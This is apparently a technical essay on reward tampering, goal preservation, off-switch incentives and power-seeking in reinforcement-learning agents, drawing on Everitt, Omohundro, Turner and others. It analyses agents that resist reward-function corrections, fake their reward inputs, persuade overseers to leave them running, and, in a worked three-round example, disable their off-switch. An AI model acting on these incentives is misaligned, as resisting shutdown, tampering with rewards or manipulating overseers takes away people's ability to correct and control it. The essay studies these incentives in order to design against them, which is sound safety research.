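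Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusions in the original gridworld. The TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor alters the parameters, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

The last result depends partly on the layout of the board. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or visit the user, so it takes the quickest route to the rock. If that route missed the user, the agent would never receive the correction. It would also flip a parameter along the way if the route crossed that parameter's tile.

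### Why TI-considering agents preserve their goals

In the TI-considering agent's diagram, the choices at different steps belong to different agents, since each may serve a different reward function. Write $R^1_3$ for the reward that the step-1 function assigns to the state at step 3. The diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

The later reward function no longer scores anything that matters to the agent at step 1, but it still guides the action at step 2, and the effects of that action do matter. In the two-agent diagram, every path from $\Theta_2$ to something that matters to the step-1 agent passes through the later decision, so $\Theta_2$ now has influence only through the agent's own future behaviour.

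We need a further argument to show that the agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function, because a path in the diagram doesn't show the direction of an incentive. Judged by the step-1 function, the best possible choice at step 2 is one that maximises that function, and an agent that still has the same function at step 2 will make such a choice. So if the agent at step 1 has no other use for $\Theta_2$, it cannot do better than to preserve the function. Preserving it here requires only that every policy that is optimal under the later function is also optimal under the present one. For example, doubling both gridworld parameters would be harmless, because the same moves would remain best.

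The agent can calculate this by backward induction. It starts with the last decision and finds the best action for each possible state and reward function. Then it moves back one step and scores the actions there with that step's reward function, using the choices it has already worked out to predict what comes next. It repeats this until it reaches the present. The calculation represents a correction as a change in later behaviour, so the agent can compare the futures with and without it.

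Steve Omohundro made the informal version of the argument famous. *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It also describes exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases, the change serves the system's present goals better than refusing it would.

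Everitt and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem. Their "realistic" agents correspond to TI-considering ones. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its initial utility function and the agent foresees the effects of self-modification, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by that function. To prove this, suppose a new policy would act worse than the original after some observation the agent considers possible. Adopting it would give a lower expected utility than keeping the original, so an agent that has chosen optimally so far would not adopt it. The next policy must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

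The result covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so its policy may act badly in situations the agent will never reach.

Hibbard (2011) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that such an agent will not modify its utility function if it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops this condition and covers agents that break ties in any way. It therefore shows that all optimal policies make only harmless changes, whereas Hibbard's result shows that at least one optimal policy makes none. This difference is important for safety because we don't get to choose which optimal policy an agent ends up with.

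An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistakes in it. The 2016 paper notes that if the designers specified the initial utility function incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. An agent that is supposed to learn its values over time will want to modify itself to stop learning. If designers make an agent explore even though this lowers its expected utility, the agent may remove the exploration. Scoring with the current reward function removes a TI-considering agent's incentive to inflate the reward, but gives it an incentive to block corrections. The 2021 paper also counts preventing a legitimate update to the reward function as reward tampering, so such an agent is tampering when it walks around its user to avoid one.

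### Removing the path through later decisions

A TI-ignoring agent lacks that reason too. When it plans its first action, the diagram of its objective contains an imaginary second action, chosen to maximise the step-1 reward function. The real $\Theta_2$ has no arrow into this imaginary action or into any reward the agent is maximising, so no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to the objective, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. The agent can plan without predicting its later reward functions. It adds up the reward that its current reward function gives to each policy's predicted states, takes the first action of the policy with the highest total, and plans again at the next step.

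Omohundro called goal preservation and similar tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. TI-ignoring planning is one way to counteract goal preservation. The agent may be intelligent enough to work out that the user will change its goals, but it ignores this when choosing what to do. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea to make agents safely interruptible, by having them optimise as if interruptions would not affect their later behaviour.

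However, the agent's indifference also means that nothing in its objective stops it from changing into something useless. The 2016 paper calls such agents "ignorant" and proves that any self-modification leaves the value they assign to a policy unchanged, so they may or may not modify themselves. In one of the paper's examples of self-modification, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. A TI-considering rover would avoid the rock because a damaged computer would choose worse actions later, whereas a TI-ignoring rover plans as if its later choices will be just as good. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues say that the choice of design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

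Some common learning algorithms ignore changes to later actions without any special design. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when the action carried out can differ from the one the policy selected, for example because a supervisor overrides it. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

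The maximum inside the brackets assumes that the agent will take the best available action in the next state $s'$. The equation contains no term for the overrides, so its solution is the policy that would be optimal without them. Langlois and Everitt conclude that such an algorithm has no incentive to hide from its supervisor or disable an off-switch to avoid being overridden. They add that it will not learn to avoid damaging itself either.

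Sarsa, a similar algorithm, can learn from the next action actually carried out, in which case it takes the overrides into account and may steer towards states where they constrain it less. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, can favour policies that avoid oversight and also policies whose internal structure merely looks acceptable to an overseer. In an earlier experiment, Q-learning ignored such changes while Sarsa adapted to them, and the experimenters suspected that the cause was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following. Langlois and Everitt showed that this is not the cause. A version of Sarsa that samples the next action from its own unmodified policy learns about that policy but still ends up ignoring the overrides.

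These results concern changes to actions, so they don't make Q-learning safe against reward tampering. If the gridworld's parameters are part of the state and the agent learns from its observed reward, the reward term in the equation already includes the effect of flipping a parameter, so Q-learning would learn to flip it. A TI-ignoring current-reward-function agent must both score the future with its current reward function and plan as if that function will continue to guide it.

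### Three assumptions about the reward function

The arguments for both designs depend on arrows that are missing from their diagrams. Everitt and colleagues state these as three assumptions.

| Assumption | Missing arrows | Which agents need it |
|---|---|---|
| Private: the implemented reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | from $\Theta_t$ to later states | both |
| Uninformative: the reward functions tell the agent nothing about how the state will change | from $\Theta_*$ to states | TI-considering |
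| State-based: the reward for a time step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function in place then | from $\Theta_t$ to the reward that a different step's function assigns to step $t$ | both |

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for the implemented reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function, and this result requires only the first and third assumptions.

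Privacy fails if other parties can read the reward function and respond to it. An agent might then rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate. In the diagram this creates a path such as $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$, which doesn't go through the agent's later decisions, so TI-ignoring planning doesn't block it. People inspect AI systems and use what they find to decide how to treat them, so the privacy assumption is hard to satisfy outside a gridworld. It also fails wherever the hardware that runs the reward program affects the rest of the world.

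The reward functions are informative if they help predict what will happen next. This is likely to be common, because users act on their preferences. Suppose a user who has decided to clear all the rocks off the board also corrects the agent to collect diamonds. The agent can then infer from the correction that the rocks are about to disappear. A TI-considering agent may have reason to tamper with its reward function just to see how the user reacts, because the reaction would help it choose better actions later. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions, so it has no use for this information.

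A reward function stops being state-based if it gives reward for properties of the reward function itself. For example, designers might add a point of reward for every step at which the diamond parameter is positive. The agent's current reward function would then reward it for changing that parameter from negative to positive, and a new arrow in the diagram would create a direct path from $\Theta_2$ to the objective.

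Adding a penalty for self-modification would break this assumption. The 2016 paper argues that agents don't need such a penalty if they foresee the consequences of modification. A penalty could also prevent useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster and leaves its behaviour essentially the same. It may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful changes.

Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions and recommend judging each case separately. I would put more weight on privacy than on the other two assumptions. Designers decide what a reward function scores and can choose TI-ignoring planning if information is a problem, but they do not control who else reacts to the program.

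### Tampering with the reward function's input

An agent can also leave its reward function alone and feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. To model such cases, they let the reward depend on an observation

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where the parameters $\Theta^O_t$ describe how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relation is normal, as when a robot turns its head. Reward-input tampering is a change that takes the relation outside its intended range.

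In the gridworld for this problem, the agent's camera shows only four tiles, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the image, which moves with the camera like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

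Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ remains when the current reward function computes $R_2$, because that function gives a fake diamond the same score as a real one. The 2016 paper notes the same limitation for its chess agent. The theorem shows that the agent won't replace its utility function, but it doesn't show that the agent won't tamper with the program that reports the state of the game.

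An agent that navigates with the same camera its reward function uses has some reason to keep the image accurate. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

One remedy is a history-based reward, which depends on all past actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designer can write a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the gridworld, this would mean rewarding one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. But a designer who knew the right policy in that detail could program it directly. History-based rewards also don't prevent reward-function tampering by themselves, because the original function cannot penalise anything once the agent has replaced it.

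### Rewards based on beliefs

Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy in response to Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $r$ the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. Using the box is therefore better whenever $P$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$, which is two thirds if $r$ is one half. As the agent explores, $P$ can rise above this threshold.

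Hibbard's solution was to compute utility from the agent's model of the world, which the agent learns from its observations and actions. He compared this to his concern for his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he judged that they were reasonably happy because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has reason to avoid delusions about them.

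In one of his two examples, an agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value of an observable yes-or-no variable. The variable can change only once every four steps, at random. By watching it, the agent can predict three of every four steps with certainty and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. The agent does not use the delusion box, because overwriting its observations would leave it guessing at every step and lower its average to 0.5.

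Hibbard acknowledged that two examples are not a general proof. If the world is deterministic and the agent has already learned an accurate model of it, the agent gains nothing from further observations and loses this reason to keep them accurate. The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and their description may not correspond to anything in that model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, so basing utility on the state of the agent's model does not guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

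Everitt and colleagues use a belief state $B_t$ to summarise what the agent has learned from its past observations and actions. A predictive model with parameters $\Theta^{PM}_t$ produces the belief state, and the reward is $R(B_t; \Theta_t)$. The meaning of a belief state depends on the model that produced it. Suppose the present model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the reward function returns the first number. After retraining, the model might represent the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. The reward would then fall from 0.9 to 0.1 even though nothing in the world had changed.

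The remedy is again for the agent at step $k$ to score the future by the beliefs that its current predictive model would form. A TI-considering agent may then have an instrumental goal to preserve that model, since a different one would lead it to act differently later. It could, for example, resist further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its later predictive models, provided that its reward function is fixed, the predictive model is private, and the agent plans as if its later decisions will not use those models as information about the world.

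That result protects the predictive model, but it doesn't cover the camera. The path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to B^1_2 \to R^1_2$$

remains, where $B^1_2$ is the belief that the step-1 model forms at step 2. It has to remain, because beliefs that observations could not affect would be useless. The case against input tampering therefore rests on the accuracy of the beliefs, and the diagram alone cannot establish it. A good predictive model takes the agent's own actions into account. Once the agent has stepped on the fake-diamond tile, the model should represent a picture on the lens, and a reward function that reads this correctly gives nothing for it.

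This requires the reward function to interpret the belief states correctly, since the agent may otherwise gain reward by entering states that the function misinterprets. The belief states must also represent progress on the task. Training the model to predict future observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if they could affect some future observation. In the gridworld they can, because trying to add a fifth fake diamond clears the lens. If the pictures could never come off, the model could predict every later image without tracking what was behind them. Designers can reduce this problem by giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has done the task, which encourages the agent to produce observations that show it has.

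### The combined design

The two remedies fit together in a TI-ignoring agent that uses both its current reward function and its current predictive model. At step $k$ it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(B^k_t; \Theta_k)\right],$$

where $B^k_t$ is the belief that the step-$k$ predictive model would form at step $t$. The agent predicts the belief states that each possible policy would lead to, adds up their rewards, takes the first action of the best policy and repeats the process at the next step. If the user has corrected the reward function or retrained the predictive model in the meantime, it uses the new version.

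Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for this agent. For the reward function and the predictive model, this follows from missing paths in the diagram, so it holds however capable the agent becomes, as long as the assumptions about the arrows are true. For the observations, it depends on how well the system represents the world and how well the reward function reads that representation, which are empirical questions about a particular machine. The design also doesn't supply a good reward function. An agent with no reason to tamper will still collect rocks if its function rewards rocks and nobody corrects it, because the design keeps the paths that run from the agent's actions to its rewards through the state of the world.

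## Why incentives to control the world remain

The designs against reward tampering leave in place the paths that run from an agent's actions to its reward through the state of the world, and those paths are enough to produce control incentives. The argument is short:

1. The task is to bring about some state of the world, such as a diamond in the goal area.
2. The agent earns reward when the world is in that state.
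3. The agent's actions can affect the state, so a directed path runs from action through state to reward.
4. By the path criterion, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on every variable along that path.

The path would still exist even if the reward function matched the designers' intentions exactly and the agent could not alter it.

Most of these incentives are harmless. Carey and colleagues give the examples of a chess program with an incentive to capture its opponent's queen and an autopilot with an incentive to move to a safe altitude. A chess program that gained nothing by influencing the board would have no reason to play well. But the same argument applies to anything else through which the agent's actions affect its reward, which can include an off-switch.

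The conclusion is still limited, because "admits" means only that some model with this graph has the incentive. Working out what an agent with no control incentives would be like helps take the argument further.

### An agent with no control incentives

The definition of a control incentive applies to utility nodes as well as to other variables. If a designer removed every control incentive from a model with one decision, including the incentive on utility itself, all policies would have the same expected utility.

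The proof takes a few lines. To test for an incentive on $U$, we reset $U$ to the value it would have had under an alternative decision $d$. That value is just $U_d$, the utility of choosing $d$. If there is no incentive on $U$, then for some optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right]$$

for every decision $d$ and every decision context that can occur. In other words, whatever the agent observes, each available decision is worth as much as the optimal one. A policy only selects among these decisions, perhaps at random, so no policy can do better or worse than another.

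The same reasoning applies to each utility node when there are several. If the agent has no incentive to control any of them, its decision does not change the expected value of any reward, and so does not change the expected value of their sum.

An agent in this position has no reason to do its task. It might deliver the diamond, but it would score just as well by standing still. An agent that prefers success to failure must therefore have a control incentive on something, even if only on its own score.

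Control incentives can remain even when every policy earns the same total reward. Suppose an agent earns one point if a room is warm and loses one point for running the heater, and the room is warm exactly when the heater runs. Its total is zero either way. But if we make the room cold while the heater is running, the total falls to −1, and if we make the room warm while the heater is off, the total rises to 1. Changing the temperature on its own changes the total, so there is a control incentive on the temperature.

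An incentive on utility alone would not worry anyone. The result becomes more informative when all of a decision's influence on reward passes through one node. In the plain rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, every path from the first move $A_1$ to a later reward passes through the next state $S_2$. Resetting $S_2$ to the state that another move would have produced therefore has the same effect on reward as making that move:

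$$U_{S_{2,d}} = U_d.$$

The test for an incentive on the state then gives the same answer as the test for an incentive on utility. There is therefore a control incentive on $S_2$ whatever the numbers in the model, unless all first moves give the same expected reward. This is a stronger conclusion than that the graph admits such an incentive.

This holds for the world taken as a whole. It doesn't reveal which part of the world carries the incentive.

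### The premise a designer could deny

To block the argument, a designer would have to score the agent so that its reward does not depend on consequences. The designer cannot change the other premises, because the user chose the task, an agent that cannot affect the state cannot perform it, and the path criterion is a theorem.

Some useful systems have no incentive to control the world. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues model a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor's utility is its accuracy, which depends on the prediction and on the grade the student later gets. No arrow runs from the prediction to the grade. Only accuracy is downstream of the prediction, so the graph admits a control incentive only on accuracy.

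This depends on the diagram having no arrow from the prediction to teaching. If teachers saw the predictions and gave less attention to students with low predicted grades, a path would run from the prediction through teaching and the grade to accuracy. The predictor could then become more accurate by making its own predictions come true.

For the content recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks with the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, so that the objective no longer depends on changes in the user's opinions. The system still has an incentive to influence the predicted clicks, and they point out that this is why it would still deliver the content people want. The argument that control incentives remain assumes that the system is rewarded for outcomes. A designer can reward actions instead, but this has a drawback discussed in a later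 section.

The designs against tampering preserve the agent's incentives to control the world. The assumption that rewards are state-based helps to prove that the agent gains nothing by changing its reward function, but it also means that the agent can gain only by changing the world. Everitt and colleagues kept this incentive deliberately, since they set out to stop tampering from being an instrumental goal "while still keeping agents motivated to complete the intended task".

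Everitt and colleagues observe that nearly all of their designs keep a sensitive variable, such as the reward function, off the agent's paths to reward in one of two ways. Either the agent uses the variable's current version to evaluate the future, or the designer replaces the variable with a hidden one that the agent cannot influence. The question here is whether these techniques could also protect the world.

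Neither works for the state as a whole. An agent that scored the future by the current state would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_k; \Theta_k)\right],$$

which is the same number whatever it does, because both $S_k$ and $\Theta_k$ are fixed before it acts. Replacing the real future with the one that a fixed safe policy would have produced gives the same result, since the agent cannot influence that imaginary future either. In both cases all policies tie. If these techniques are to protect the world without making the agent useless, designers have to apply them to selected parts of it.

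### TI-ignoring planning is ordinary planning

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the present reward function will guide all its later actions. This doesn't weaken the agent's interest in its own future, because at each step it solves an ordinary planning problem.

In the pseudo-code of Everitt and colleagues, a TI-ignoring agent chooses among policies just as a standard agent does, except that from its present state $s_t$ it values each policy $\pi$ at

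$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta_t) \,\middle|\, s_t, \pi\right].$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current value of the reward parameters. Since the agent treats it as a constant, we can write $r(s)$ for $R(s; \theta_t)$, and the sum becomes $r(S_{t+1}) + \dots + r(S_m)$. This is the objective of a plain Markov decision process with reward function $r$.

The problem must also have a transition function that doesn't involve the reward parameters. The privacy assumption ensures this because it rules out any direct effect of the implemented reward function on the state. The same assumption that keeps the reward function off the agent's paths to reward therefore also makes the rest of the problem ordinary.

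In the gridworld with the user and the parameter tiles, for example, the agent first solves the original rocks-and-diamonds puzzle with the signs swapped and treats the special tiles as ordinary floor. After the user corrects the parameters, it solves the puzzle again with the right signs.

Over an episode, a TI-ignoring agent may begin several different plans, and its overall behaviour may not be optimal for any single reward function. But each action is optimal in some ordinary Markov decision process, and the agent has all the incentives of that process when it chooses the action. Any theorem about optimal policies in such processes, including the theorems about power in the next section, therefore applies to the agent one step at a time.

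A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions may serve a different reward function, so it isn't an ordinary planner in this sense. But its diagram still contains the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R^1_2$, on which its current reward function evaluates the next state, so it has incentives to control the world as well as to preserve its goal.

### Designs that learn the reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe two more designs in which the agent plans for corrections without resisting them. Both designs also keep the path through the state.

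A direct learning agent maximises the intended reward $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. It can't observe $\Theta_*$, so it starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it using data from the user. It can't tamper with $\Theta_*$ because no action affects it. In the gridworld, if the agent knows the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect, then collects it.

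The counterfactual design uses the reward function that the user would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

In both designs the agent earns its reward from the actual states $S_t$, so the four-step argument applies unchanged. Learning also gives the agent a new reason to influence people. Under assumptions similar to those for the earlier designs, a direct learning agent's only instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. Designers often want this, because it leads the agent to find out more about its task. But an agent with no reason to corrupt its reward function can still have reason to seriously harm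 the user. Everitt and colleagues note, for example, that it might forcefully interrogate the user to find out what the reward function should be.

### Splitting the state

The single node $S_t$ may represent the entire universe, so a designer learns very little from finding an incentive to control it. The split below separates four parts of $S_t$. The reward parameters $\Theta_t$ already have their own node.

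| Part of the state | What it affects at the next step | Path from the first action to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task $G_t$: diamonds in the goal area | $G_{t+1}$, because diamonds stay where they are | $A_1 \to G_2 \to R_2$ |
| Resources $M_t$: the charge in the battery | $G_{t+1}$, because a machine without power moves nothing | $A_1 \to M_2 \to G_3 \to R_3$ |
| Off-switch $F_t$: working or disabled | $G_{t+1}$, because a stopped machine moves nothing | $A_1 \to F_2 \to G_3 \to R_3$ |
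| Overseer $H_t$: what the overseer believes about the agent | $G_{t+1}$, because the overseer may use the switch, and $\Theta_{t+1}$, because the overseer may correct the reward function | $A_1 \to H_2 \to G_3 \to R_3$ |

Only the task has an arrow into the reward. The reward function counts diamonds and has no term for batteries, switches or people, but these still lie on paths to the reward because future diamonds depend on them. Checking the reward function for a term for the off-switch would therefore miss the incentive to control it.

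Each of these three paths requires a later step at which the agent's influence affects its reward. At the last action of an episode, the agent can still change the battery, the switch and the overseer, but no later reward can depend on them. By the path criterion, the agent then has no incentive to control any of the three, and only its incentive to do the task remains.

As shown earlier, the state as a whole carries an incentive unless all the agent's actions tie. After the split, the same holds for the four parts taken together, but which parts carry an incentive on their own depends on the numbers. For example, if the battery always holds enough charge for the whole episode, resetting it to any level the agent could have brought about changes nothing, so there is no incentive on it.

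An agent can influence its reward through the overseer in two ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has hypothesised that an advanced system would manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. *Agent Incentives* interprets this as a control incentive on the objective function or on the overseer's behaviour. The split diagram shows that an agent can have one of these incentives without the other. For an agent that maximises observed reward, the path $A_1 \to H_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$ gives it reason to influence the overseer's corrections. TI-ignoring planning with the current reward function blocks that path, so the agent gains nothing by persuading the overseer to change its reward function. It doesn't block $A_1 \to H_2 \to G_3 \to R_3$, so the agent may still gain a great deal by persuading the overseer to leave it running.

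Splitting the state can also give false reassurance. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the off-switch and the reward parameters sit on the same circuit board, and the only way to disable the switch is to short-circuit the board. An agent with reason to disable the switch will then also scramble its reward parameters, leaving the user with a broken reward function. The agent still has no control incentive on the parameters, because the definition does not count side effects that do not affect utility.

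### A diamond, an off-switch and a reward parameter

A constructed three-round example quantifies the path through the off-switch. In round 1, the agent either delivers a diamond, disables its off-switch, or raises its reward per diamond from 1 to 10. A working switch stops the agent after round 1 with probability $p$. If the agent is still running, it delivers one diamond in each of rounds 2 and 3.

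The last two columns show each action's value to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that uses its current reward function.

| Action in round 1 | Diamonds in round 1 | Chance of running in rounds 2 and 3 | Observed reward | Current reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | 1 | $1-p$ | $1 + 2(1-p)$ | $1 + 2(1-p)$ |
| Disable the switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise the reward to 10 | 0 | $1-p$ | $20(1-p)$ | $2(1-p)$ |

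The agent that maximises observed reward raises its reward whenever $p$ is below 0.9. Above 0.9, the switch is so likely to stop the agent that it gains more by disabling the switch, even at one point per diamond.

The current-reward-function agent scores each later diamond at one point even if the parameter has changed, so raising the reward is always worth exactly one point less to it than delivering a diamond. This is true for both TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents, because the agent will deliver diamonds in rounds 2 and 3 whether they are worth 1 point or 10.

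The remaining options are to deliver a diamond in round 1 or disable the switch. An agent that disables the switch gives up the diamond in round 1 but saves $2p$ diamonds on average in the later rounds, so disabling is better when $p$ is above one half.

To check for a control incentive on the switch, we keep the best action fixed and change the switch's state. If the best action is to deliver a diamond, we disable the switch. If the best action is to disable the switch, we make it work again, but the agent has still spent round 1 disabling it.

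| | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Disable the switch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise the reward to 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Best action | deliver | deliver | disable |
| Value of the best action after resetting the switch | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Control incentive on the switch | no | yes | yes |

When $p$ is 0, nobody ever uses the switch, so disabling it would make no difference. There is therefore no control incentive on it, even though the graph contains the path.

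When $p$ is 0.2, the agent delivers a diamond and expects 2.6. If the switch were disabled and the diamond still delivered, it would expect 3. Because these values differ, the incentive exists, even though the best policy leaves the switch alone. The definition considers the switch apart from everything else the decision affects. Disabling it would add 0.4 of a diamond, but the agent would have to give up a whole diamond to do so.

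When $p$ is 0.6, the agent acts on the incentive. It disables the switch and expects 2, instead of the 0.8 it would expect if the switch still worked.

The agent has no incentive to control the later reward parameter at any value of $p$. Whichever action the agent takes, resetting that parameter to 1 or 10 leaves the total unchanged, because the agent scores every diamond with the parameter it has in round 1.

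These verdicts also hold under Carey and colleagues' stricter wording, which considers every optimal policy. The agent observes nothing that varies in round 1, so there is only one context, and each column of the table has a single best action. At $p = 0.5$, delivering and disabling tie at 2, but resetting the switch changes the total to 3 if the agent delivers and to 1 if it disables, so the incentive exists under both actions. The later version of the definition, which covers sets of variables, also gives these verdicts, because resetting the switch and the reward parameter together produces the same totals as resetting the switch alone.

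The incentive on the switch therefore exists for every $p$ above zero, and with two later rounds its size is $2p$. The agent has a stronger reason to disable the switch when overseers are more likely to use it. The incentive also grows with the number of rounds left. With 100 later rounds, disabling the switch saves $100p$ diamonds on average and still gives up only one, so it becomes the better choice once $p$ exceeds 0.01.

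At $p = 0.6$, the agent that maximises observed reward tampers to raise its reward and leaves the switch working. The current-reward-function agent has no reason to raise its reward this way, so its best remaining option is to disable the switch. Removing the incentive to tamper has therefore made the agent resist shutdown. This is partly because the example allows only one action in round 1. If the first agent could do both, it would also disable the switch, and would expect 20 points instead of 8. The example shows that a proof about the reward parameter can hold at every value of $p$ while the agent's treatment of the switch depends on $p$, though it gives no reason to prefer agents that tamper.

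The example also treats shutdown as an event in the world that stops the machine, so no more diamonds arrive. TI-ignoring planning ignores only changes to later reward functions, so the agent still includes the loss of power in its predictions. A designer could instead treat shutdown as an override of the agent's later actions and make the planner ignore overrides, as Q-learning does in the analysis by Langlois and Everitt. Such an agent would plan as if $p$ were 0. It would expect 3 from delivering a diamond and 2 from disabling the switch, so it would deliver the diamond however likely its overseers were to stop it. This requires a separate design decision about the switch, beyond scoring the future with the current reward function.

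## What separates a control incentive from power-seeking

The diamond-delivering agent has a control incentive on its off-switch even when the switch has only a one-in-five chance of stopping it, yet it leaves the switch alone and delivers the diamond. Calling that agent power-seeking would be a mistake. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an agent can influence something that matters to its reward without gaining any such ability. To get from a control incentive to power-seeking, one has to add at least four conditions:

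1. Control of the variable helps with many different goals, not only with the one the agent happens to have.
2. More control is better for the agent. The definition of a control incentive leaves this open, because it requires only that expected utility changes.
3. The gain exceeds the cost, including the value of whatever the agent gives up.
4. The agent acts on the incentive, which means it has to find the opportunity, plan for it and carry out the plan.

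The coffee-fetching robot from Ward and colleagues' work on intention is a harmless test case. Suppose it earns a point for each cup it serves and has no beans unless it buys some. If we reset the beans to "none" and leave the rest of its plan in place, it loses its points, so it has a control incentive on the beans.

| Added condition | Coffee beans | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Control helps with many goals | No. A robot that sweeps floors has no use for beans | Yes, for almost any goal that needs the machine to keep running |
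| More control is better | Only up to the day's orders | Usually, unless people's use of the switch would benefit the agent |
| The gain exceeds the cost | Yes, since a bag is cheap | Depends on how likely shutdown is and what disabling the switch costs |
| The agent acts on it | Yes, it buys the beans | Depends on whether the agent finds a way and carries it out |

The robot profits from buying beans, but beans give it no general ability, and it has no use for a large stockpile. If it could sell the beans, they would work more like money, and the case would be less clearly harmless. In the off-switch case, staying on is useful for most purposes, so whether the agent seeks power depends mainly on what it would have to give up to disable the switch and whether it would do so.

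The exception in the table concerns agents that are unsure of their goals. Such an agent can do better by leaving the switch working if people press it when the agent is about to do the wrong thing. Clark accepts this exception in *The Veto Variable* (2026), provided that the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the people who use the switch are rational enough.

### Power as average achievable value

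The best-known formal treatment of power comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their examples are that money helps with many goals, while a person in physical restraints can pursue few. To measure this in a Markov decision process, they drop the agent's own reward function and consider a whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions. For each reward function $R$, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest expected discounted reward that an agent can collect starting from state $s$. The POWER of the state is then

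$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state that it can never leave collects $R(s)$ at every step, for a discounted total of $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $R(s)$ and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives $R(s)$ again, so the POWER of the shutdown state is the average reward, one half. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose the state with the higher reward, and the larger of two such random numbers averages two thirds.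 With $n$ states to choose from, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, or about 0.91 for ten states.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more of it. This builds the first condition into the definition, because a state has high POWER only if it is useful for many of the reward functions in $\mathcal{D}$. An instrumental control incentive, in contrast, depends on one agent's own utility. If the robot's kitchen and its shutdown state were both part of a large Markov decision process, POWER would measure how useful each position is to agents with many different goals.

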